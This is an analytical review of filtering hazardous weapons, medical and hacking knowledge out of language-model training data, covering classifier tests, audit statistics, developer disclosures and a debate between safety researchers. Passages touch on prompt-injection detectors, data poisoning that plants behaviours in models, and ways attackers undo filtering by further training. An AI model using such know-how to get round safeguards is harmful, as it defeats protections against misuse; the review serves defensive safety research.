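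A small share of tokens therefore accounts for much of what the model learns, which is encouraging for token filters. The experiment does not show whether a topic classifier would find the same tokens. The tokens were also chosen by their effect on the same benchmark that was used for the final measurement. A practical drawback of using the method as a filter is that the developer must first train a model on the hazardous text to learn which tokens to remove.

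*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) deals with missed text differently. During training, its method steers what the model learns from text labelled as hazardous into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer later removes. Unlabelled hazardous text also mostly changed the reserved parameters. In a test on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, the method gave a better trade-off than removing articles.

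### Removing passages or marking them

A developer who can locate hazardous passages can mark them instead of removing them. Lee and colleagues put a special marker before each hazardous sentence during further training, then taught the model to give hazardous answers when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. Users never get the marker. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters fell from 79.2% to 17.9% on the WMDP biology questions, while its average on three groups of MMLU subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The knowledge stays in the weights, so the method suits only models that a company keeps on its own servers.

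They argue for marking because a model refuses hazardous questions more precisely when it has kept the relevant knowledge. In 24 training runs, models that had kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without refusing ordinary virology ones. Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

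The two results are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. A model that has never learned medicine can easily tell it from everyday requests, since the whole subject is unfamiliar. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology takes some knowledge of both. Rathi and Radford's filtered models were indeed poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes a whole field can probably still train the model to refuse questions about it, but may not be able to make it refuse only the dangerous ones.

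### The cost of scoring every token

Scoring tokens takes little more computation than scoring documents with the same model, because a document classifier also has to read every token. Running the 448-million-parameter pair over the corpus would add 8% to the compute for training a 1.8-billion-parameter model, 2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.04% for a 400-billion-parameter model, by the formula *P*<sub>c</sub>/3*P*<sub>m</sub>. Training the pair took roughly 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPs, less than a fifth of what the whole Deep Ignorance filter used.

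It is harder to save work with a cascade when filtering tokens. A blocklist like the one in Deep Ignorance saves work by clearing documents with few suspicious terms, but a token filter is meant to find stray passages in those same documents. In the case of medicine, 77% of documents contain at least one relevant token, so a first stage that caught all of these documents would clear less than a quarter of the corpus. Weapons knowledge is much rarer, so a broad blocklist might still clear most of the corpus, but nobody has published a test of token filtering on weapons knowledge.

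Developers also can't save much by scanning only the later part of the training data. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, token filtering became about ten times less effective.

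## Why a better test score can give a worse filter

Developers usually choose a classifier by its score on a labelled test set, whether it judges tokens or whole documents. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of several detectors for text on CBRN weapons. When they combined the detector that had the best test score with the runner-up, the pair filtered worse than the runner-up alone.

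### The six detectors

There were six detectors, counting the two versions of a method called holdout loss separately:

| Detector | What it looks for | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Patterns learned from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
| Prompted judge | Content that violates a written CBRN constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Text that a model trained on harmful documents predicts unusually well | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
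| Holdout loss, prompted | The same, but with the harmful documents placed in the model's prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Single words and pairs of neighbouring words | None |
| Name matcher | A high density of names from a list | None |

Holdout loss compares two models' predictions of the same document. If *L* is a model's average loss per token, the score is

*s* = *L*<sub>base</sub> − *L*<sub>specialised</sub>.

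The score is the base model's loss on a document minus the specialised model's loss. If the base model has a loss of 2.5 and the specialised model has 2.0, the score is 0.5. The specialised model predicts the text much better, so the document probably resembles the harmful text that model was trained on. On a football report, both models might have a loss of about 2.5, for a score near zero. The specialised model's loss alone would be a poor guide, because any model predicts repetitive text well, including harmless lists and legal boilerplate. Using the difference between the two losses corrects for this.

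The synthetic test set consisted of Claude's answers to WMDP questions (harmful) and to MMLU chemistry and biology questions (harmless). The prompted judge had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. This gap is small. On 500 documents, half of them harmful, the judge would make about 20 mistakes and the classifier about 30. The post does not give the actual size of the test. The researchers did not score the name matcher, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm.

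### Three filters and their results

Because of the judge's cost, Chen and colleagues built three filters around the fine-tuned classifier. One used the classifier alone, another let the name matcher flag documents in parallel, and the third added the prompted judge as a second step. They then trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that other documents replaced those removed and the datasets stayed the same size.

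For multiple-choice tests, they measured the effect of filtering with a relative score:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%).

A relative score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that it removed everything the model knew beyond guessing.

The name matcher brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. The filter with the judge did worse than the classifier alone. The model trained on that filter's output scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

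The researchers therefore chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, or from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points above chance. The relative score is 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, which is the reported 33% reduction. Measured against the full 33.7%, the drop is 9%.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since random guessing would still score 25%. But the unfiltered model scored little above chance, so filtering could not lower its score much. If a model has either learned an answer or guesses at random, these accuracies mean that it had learned about 11.6% of the answers without filtering and 7.7% with it.

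At the same threshold, the researchers found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general MMLU questions or natural science. The mathematics results were noisier than the rest, and filtering improved them at some thresholds but worsened them at others.

### Why the judge didn't help

Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in the test. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows how much this can matter for detectors of hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. One detector caught 99.9% of the synthetic malicious records but 86.2% of the original ones.

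Synthetic or altered data can also change which detector looks better. One detector wrongly flagged 19.9% of the original harmless records, but only 3.2% of harmless records wrapped in extra text. A simpler detector flagged 6.3% of the originals and 5.8% of the wrapped records. A developer who tested only on wrapped records would have chosen the first detector, which had about three times as many false alarms on the originals. A gap of 0.02 between two CBRN detectors could easily be misleading in a similar way.

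The researchers also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. This is plausible, but the two detectors may differ less than it implies. In Anthropic's method for training such classifiers, a language model generates the labelled examples from a written constitution, so the classifier's definition of harm also starts as a set of instructions. Rerunning the filter with a longer, more detailed prompt would test the researchers' explanation.

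Another possibility is that the second step, the judge, lost recall. If the filter removes a document only when both steps flag it, the judge can only put documents back into the training data. But an F1 score of 0.96 requires recall of at least 92%, so the judge missed at most 8% of the harmful synthetic documents. To undo most of the filter's effect, it would have to miss far more of the real ones. Lost recall can therefore explain the result only if the synthetic test was also misleading.

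None of these explanations accounts for a CBRN score above the unfiltered model's. Other documents replaced the removed ones, so the filter could have raised the density of relevant text only if the documents it removed contained less of it than a random selection would. Noise is a more likely cause. The post reports an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 points for each accuracy. If those are standard errors, a filter with no effect would often have a relative score of 1.05 or more.

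Noise is much less likely to explain the success of the classifier alone, since a drop of 2.9 points is about five times the combined uncertainty. But the post does not explain which sources of error the 0.4 includes. Sampling error on WMDP's 3,668 questions would be about 0.8 points, and more on the biology and chemistry questions alone, though it partly cancels out when two models answer the same questions. Chance differences between training runs would not cancel out, and measuring them would require repeated runs, which the post does not mention. The researchers also picked the threshold after seeing results for several, so 33% is probably a slight overestimate.

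The most likely explanation is that the judge cleared many real documents that the classifier had correctly flagged, so the filter had almost no effect, and that noise caused the small increase. An inexpensive check would be to have experts label a few hundred real documents that the classifier flagged and count how many of the hazardous ones the judge cleared.

### What the post leaves out

The biggest omission is the amount of text each filter removed. A filter that achieved the same drop in CBRN accuracy by removing 0.1% of the corpus would be far more precise than one that removed 10%. Without this figure, readers can't compare the filter with the one in Deep Ignorance, or tell whether the two-step filter failed because it removed too little text or because it removed the wrong text.

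The post describes the trained models only as "medium" in size. The researchers leave to future work how the models would respond to further training on harmful text.

The researchers may also have underestimated the filter's side effects. They used MMLU questions to measure damage to natural science, the area most at risk, and answers to the same kind of questions made up the harmless half of the classifier test. Detectors that do well on that test are good at recognising MMLU-style science as harmless, so the filter may do more damage to science that MMLU doesn't cover.

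### When better classifiers do make better filters

The Anthropic researchers never ran the judge on the whole corpus, so their experiment does not show that it would have been a worse filter on its own. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* provide a more direct comparison.

They filtered FineWeb-Edu with each of six token classifiers, whose F1 scores on web documents ranged from 0.812 to 0.894. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 20% of the tokens, then trained language models with up to 521 million parameters. Classifiers with higher F1 scores generally made better filters, meaning that models trained on the filtered data became worse at medical text for a given loss of ability on other text.

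This comparison avoids several problems in Anthropic's. The test documents came from the corpus the researchers were filtering, each classifier worked alone and removed the same amount of text, and the classifiers' scores were further apart. However, Rathi and Radford also used their automatic labels to choose which medical tokens counted when they tested the trained models, so a classifier that copied mistakes in those labels would look better both as a classifier and as a filter.

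The test score of a classifier that selects high-quality text can also fail to show how well it works as a filter. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that such filters improve language models, but not because the selected text is closer to the high-quality examples the classifier learned from. In some experiments, training on the filtered text worked better than training on the examples themselves. A developer who judged these filters by how closely the selected text resembles the examples might therefore choose the wrong one.

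### How much a few errors matter

Rathi and Radford also made their best classifier worse on purpose. They randomly reversed some of its decisions about the corpus, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out, and trained new models. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of reversed decisions is *r*, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

When accuracy is 89%, reversing 5% of decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the error rate was high.

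*Beyond Data Filtering* found the same sensitivity in an attempt to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories escaped the filter. How much a model learns depends on the absolute amount of text that remains, which can be large even when recall is high. The corpus had about 720 million Spanish tokens, so a filter with 99% recall would still leave about 7 million.

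It is unclear whether larger models make this problem worse. *Beyond Data Filtering* argues that they do, because data-poisoning research found that the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stays roughly constant as models grow. Larger models train on more text, so a filter with fixed recall would miss more hazardous documents. But learning a planted behaviour is different from learning a scientific field. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which may learn from very few examples.

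A low threshold can make up for some errors. The filter then removes nearly all the hazardous text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains. When Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold, large enough models came closer to being bad at medicine and good at everything else, though performance on non-medical text still fell.

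They conclude that even bad classifiers can become good filters this way. The experiment supports only part of that claim, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier and did not test a bad one. The approach also assumes that a developer can afford a larger model and has more text than it needs. In a narrow field such as virology, a low threshold could remove most of the available literature.

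Developers can also make training less dependent on perfect labels. With the removable parameters in *Beyond Data Filtering*, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the finished model about as much Spanish as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary one. *DETER* instead uses the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the documents with the highest medical scores. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. Both papers used proxy subjects and fairly small models.

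### Auditing what the filter removed

Test scores can mislead, so a developer should also check the filter's decisions on the real corpus. Precision is fairly easy to check, because reviewers can read a random sample of flagged documents and count how many are hazardous. The sample should cover the whole range of scores above the threshold, since documents with top scores may be much clearer cases than those just above it.

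When Minder and colleagues audited a harm classifier in this way, Claude confirmed only 2.7% of the 975 top-scored documents as severe and rated 61% benign. The 2.7% has a sampling error of about one percentage point either way, so a larger sample would not have changed the conclusion.

Lower scores were unreliable too. The researchers treated documents with a score of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 4.7% of the corpus. More than half of these had a score of exactly 3, and Claude gave a lower score to 85% of the ones it checked. Together with the benign documents among the top scores, at least three-fifths of the documents the classifier flagged as harmful would score below 3 by Claude's ratings. One of the study's comparison models skipped training on every flagged document, about 5.5% of its tokens, so most of what its filter removed was probably harmless.

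The audit is a warning about trusting top scores, but its 2.7% is not an estimate of a CBRN filter's precision, because the classifier measured harm in general rather than weapons knowledge. Auditing a CBRN filter requires reviewers who can judge whether a document contains dangerous technical information. Chen and colleagues checked flagged text themselves but gave no sample size or precision.

### Auditing what the filter kept

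Recall is much harder to check. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no number of labels on flagged documents can put a useful limit on how many hazardous documents a filter missed, so someone has to read documents the filter kept.

Suppose reviewers read *n* random kept documents and find nothing hazardous. If a share *p* of the kept documents is hazardous, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives

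*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

With 95% confidence, the true share is therefore no more than about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 10,000 documents limits it to about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 300,000 misses among a billion kept documents.

Finding no hazardous documents in a random sample of 10,000 may not show that the filter works. If 100 documents in a million are hazardous, an unfiltered set of a billion contains 100,000 of them, yet a random sample of 10,000 from that set has a 37% chance of containing none.

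To rule out more than 1,000 misses among a billion documents, an auditor would have to read about 3 million of them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that reliably ruling out *m* misses among *N* kept documents requires reading on the order of *N*/*m* documents, even if the auditor chooses each one based on earlier results.

The developer needs samples of both flagged and kept documents to turn an upper limit on misses into a lower limit on recall. Suppose an audit of the flagged documents shows that the filter caught at least 500,000 hazardous ones, and an audit of the kept documents shows it missed at most 300,000. Recall is then at least 500,000 / 800,000, or 62.5%. These limits hold only if the developer finalizes the filter and its threshold before looking at the audit labels. If the developer adjusts the filter to catch the misses found in the audit, testing the new version requires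 a fresh sample.

### Reading where misses are likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of a limited number of readings. The developer divides the kept documents into groups, or strata, that probably contain different shares of hazardous text, and samples each one separately. If group *h* has *N<sub>h</sub>* documents and reviewers find *k<sub>h</sub>* hazardous ones among the *n<sub>h</sub>* they read, the estimated share of all *N* kept documents that is hazardous is

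*p̂* = Σ (*N<sub>h</sub>* / *N*) × (*k<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>*).

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this method for online platforms, which EU law requires to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. A classifier sorts posts into groups by score, and people label a sample from each group. The results are then weighted to correct for sampling some groups more heavily than others, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but still right on average.

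The paper's example is a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, which was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of those it kept. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value by ordinary random sampling requires reading about 2,200 comments. For a hazard found in 100 of every million documents, it would require reading nearly a million documents.

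Here is how 10,000 readings might be divided among a billion kept documents, with made-up results:

| Filter's score | Documents | Read | Hazardous | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 4,000 | 80 | 20,000 |
| Middling | 49 million | 4,000 | 2 | 24,500 |
| Lowest | 950 million | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 billion | 10,000 | 82 | 44,500 |

If 44,500 is the true number, a simple random sample of the same size would most likely have contained no hazardous documents. The stratified sample gives the developer an estimate of the misses and 82 examples to learn from.

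Grouping documents by the filter's score does not give a better guarantee than a simple random sample. Reviewers found no hazardous documents among the 2,000 they read from the lowest-scoring group, but that group could still contain about 1.4 million. A random sample of 10,000 with no hazardous documents would allow only 300,000. The lowest-scoring group may also contain whole types of hazardous document that the filter never learned to recognise. To find them, the developer can group documents by something else, such as their source and format or the score of an unrelated detector. If that detector gives high scores to some of the documents the filter misses, those documents will fall into a small group that reviewers can sample heavily.

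*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports a small stratified audit. The researchers had excluded 591 papers from a literature review and grouped them into 41 categories by reason for exclusion. A second reader rechecked 122 of them, at least two from each category, and found that seven (5.7%) belonged in the review. Weighting the categories by size lowered the estimated share of wrongly excluded papers to 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 8.4%. The researchers concluded that they had probably missed about 21 more papers among those nobody reread.

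They also point out that the audit covers only papers their searches found, so it can't detect papers the searches missed. For the same reason, an audit of a cascade has to include documents that the blocklist never passed to the classifier.

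## What AI developers say they use

Outsiders can't audit a commercial filter this way because they have neither the corpus nor the filter's scores. They rely on model cards, research posts and remarks by staff to learn about filtering for weapons knowledge. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists five current safeguard practices: pretraining data filtering, post-training methods, monitoring, access control and tests before release. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists data filtering as a common measure.

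According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter their training data, but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks.

### OpenAI's reused filter

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it filtered the models' pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and that it reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. The card's section on pretraining doesn't define "hazardous" or explain whether the filters are word lists, trained classifiers or prompted judges. It also omits the share of text removed and the filters' precision and recall.

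Reusing a filter saves work, but the new corpus may differ from the one the filter was built for. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens with a focus on science, engineering, mathematics, code and general knowledge. If this corpus contained more science than the old one, it would also contain more harmless papers that resemble hazardous ones, and the same threshold would produce more false alarms.

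*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data by a factor of about two. OpenAI's o4-mini had no such reduction, so the researchers expected it to beat gpt-oss on biology tests. They trained both models not to refuse and found that gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology, just as it did on general tests. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins".

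This is weak evidence about classifiers, because downsampling doesn't involve judging which documents are dangerous. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in five of them had a 3% chance of disappearing completely (1/2<sup>5</sup>). If it instead showed the model each document half as often, every fact could have remained. Wallace and colleagues mention no difference in the data other than the downsampling. If o4-mini's data went through the same CBRN filters, the comparison doesn't measure the filters' effect.

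Another reason for doubt is that gpt-oss-120b still scores 86% on the WMDP biology questions. OpenAI's filter may have targeted something much narrower than the proxy knowledge these questions test, or it may have missed many documents. The model may also work out some answers from general biology. Telling these explanations apart would require a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter.

### Anthropic's experiments

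Anthropic has published more about its methods, but the experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't show what the company does with Claude's training data.

Anthropic's later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* refers to the CBRN filtering as earlier work and calls filtering "a blunt instrument". It says companies today limit access to dangerous knowledge through classifiers and refusal training. That suggests filtering is not Anthropic's main safeguard, but doesn't rule out some filtering of Claude's data.

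The post introduces GRAM, an alternative that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio. Like the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, GRAM confines what the model learns from risky text to removable parameters, with a separate group for each subject. The developer can delete the virology group for ordinary users and keep it for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model.

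GRAM still needs a way to identify the virology text, but false alarms do less harm than they do with filtering. If a classifier wrongly flags a vaccine paper, filtering removes it for every user. With GRAM, the model still learns from the paper, and users with access to the virology group benefit. Missed hazardous documents are still a problem, because the rest of the model can learn from them.

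In tests on seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM was about as effective as filtering at limiting the models' knowledge. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

### Moonshot's hacking data

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published a comparison of a large model with and without data removal, but it removed text on cybersecurity rather than CBRN weapons. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the most dangerous hacking abilities.

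Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as post-training increased. The company traced this to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept general coding tasks.

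Moonshot then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed software flaws. A version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the data therefore prevented about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

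The result doesn't show how good Moonshot's detector was. The detector may have missed much of the security text, or the model may have learned to attack software mainly from ordinary programming. Moonshot also changed two things at once, only one of which involved finding documents. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are now public, so anyone can test the released model, but repeating the comparison would also require the version trained on the unfiltered data.

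The table compares these disclosures with Deep Ignorance. The gpt-oss column covers the model card and the paper by Wallace and colleagues, and the Kimi column is based on press accounts and Maier's summary of the launch post.

| | gpt-oss | Anthropic's experiment | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Deep Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Harmful content, mainly biosecurity | CBRN weapons | Hacking | Proxy knowledge in biology |
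| Detector | GPT-4o's CBRN filters, type not given | Small fine-tuned language model | Not given | Blocklist, then ModernBERT |
| Share removed | Not given | Not given | Not given | 4.96% of annealing documents |
| Accuracy of the detector | Not given | F1 score on synthetic documents | Not given | Scores on a test set partly labelled by Llama |
| Comparison model without the filter | None | Yes | Yes, for both changes together | Yes |

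### Can a classifier be precise enough?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on X in 2026 that the company had looked into filtering training data for chemical and biological weapons and decided that it wasn't the right fit. Removing only text directly related to such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research might have helped, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove such a broad range of biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists.

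Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic had also tried filtering the data that teaches models to do this, but the filtering did not give enough assurance. Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, which the company can update when someone finds a new attack. Wei objected specifically to filtering for chemical and biological weapons, and left open the possibility of filtering subjects with little beneficial use, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

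Kyle O'Brien, first author of the Deep Ignorance paper, replied that Wei had left out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. O'Brien asked:

- how much dangerous ability fell compared with neighbouring scientific knowledge
- whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages
- whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or trained the model further on safe text to repair the damage
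- whether the tests were textbook-style questions or practical tasks written by experts
- whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The question about replacement matters because a model can lose knowledge of ordinary biology in two ways. The classifier may delete harmless documents, or the developer may replace the deleted documents with text on other subjects. O'Brien said that replacing the flagged documents with general biology text had repaired most of the damage in the Deep Ignorance experiments. A developer who skipped this step could blame the classifier for a loss that better replacement data would have prevented.

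O'Brien's main evidence was the 7-billion-parameter model from that study, which showed that a filter can bring the WMDP score of a model that size close to chance without a notable loss on MMLU biology. It is less convincing evidence that a filter spares the science Wei wanted to protect, because even the unfiltered model scored only about 45% on MMLU as a whole and so probably knew little advanced biology that a filter could damage. The filtered models also still scored about ten points above chance on one of the two WMDP versions.

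Anthropic's published result doesn't settle the argument either. Chen and colleagues reported a 33% relative reduction, but this was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points. That may be no bigger than the "relatively small effects" Wei described, though Wei gave no figures for comparison.

Both sides accept that precise filtering is difficult. O'Brien expected simple filters to be imprecise, but thought public research was too new to show how precise a good one could be. O'Brien also suggested that developers handle false alarms by training a general model on filtered data, then training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. Most users would never need the wrongly removed text, but Wei's concern would still apply to the many biologists and students who rely on the general version.

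Since then, O'Brien (2026) has become more doubtful that filtering can safeguard open-weight models, because attackers can train the model further or paste the missing information into a prompt. O'Brien now worries that the Deep Ignorance paper was too optimistic, and considers Moonshot's results weak. These doubts are about what attackers can do after filtering, so they don't affect the dispute over classifier precision.

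### Measurements that would decide it

A narrow filter can have a small effect for two reasons, and Wei's account fits both. The filter may miss many of the documents it is meant to remove, in which case a better classifier would help. Or the model may learn the same things from ordinary science, in which case even a perfect classifier would fail unless the developer widened the definition of what to remove.

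An experiment with proxy knowledge could separate them. The developer would start with a corpus that experts had cleared of proxy documents as far as possible, then add a known set of such documents. One model would train on everything, a second on what remained after the classifier had run, and a third on the corpus without the added documents. If *A* is a model's accuracy on questions about the added material, the classifier's share of the achievable reduction is

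(*A*<sub>everything</sub> − *A*<sub>classifier</sub>) / (*A*<sub>everything</sub> − *A*<sub>perfect</sub>),

where *A*<sub>perfect</sub> belongs to the third model. If the three models scored 60%, 50% and 35%, the classifier would have achieved 10 of a possible 25 points, or 40%. There would be plenty of room for a better one. If they scored 60%, 57% and 56%, the classifier would already be doing most of what any classifier could, and the remaining knowledge would be coming from ordinary text. The scores would need to come from several training runs, since differences this small could otherwise be due to chance.

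A developer with an existing filter could publish its precision with much less work. If specialists read 400 randomly chosen documents that the filter removed, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. To answer Wei's objection, the developer would need separate samples for fields such as virology and organic chemistry, and would need to know what share of each field's documents the filter removed.

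Two filters that remove the same share of a corpus could do very different amounts of damage. Suppose virology makes up 0.1% of the corpus and other biology 2%. One filter that removes 0.2% of the corpus could delete all of the virology and 5% of the other biology, while another could delete no virology and 10% of the other biology. The first would make the model much less useful to virologists, and the second might have little effect.

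It would also help to audit the documents the filter kept, since even a rough upper limit on the number of hazardous documents it missed could show whether a narrow filter had failed to find its targets. A developer should publish its definition of "hazardous", or at least let outside specialists apply it to the same documents. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a filter has high precision only because its definition is broad enough to count ordinary virology as hazardous.

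The last thing to measure is the trade-off in trained models between dangerous ability and ability in neighbouring science. A developer could plot one against the other at different filter thresholds, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* does for medicine and biology, with the replacement data held constant. The plot should cover several model sizes, because results at 7 billion parameters may not hold for much larger models. The tests should include practical tasks with and without search tools, since a filter might lower exam scores but barely affect a model that can look things up.

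A developer could publish nearly all of these figures without revealing its blocklist or any hazardous text. GovAI lists a 2025 reporting standard called STREAM, which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in AI models. A similar standard for data filters could require developers to report how they define hazardous text, the share of data removed from each field, the error rates and the number of documents that specialists read.
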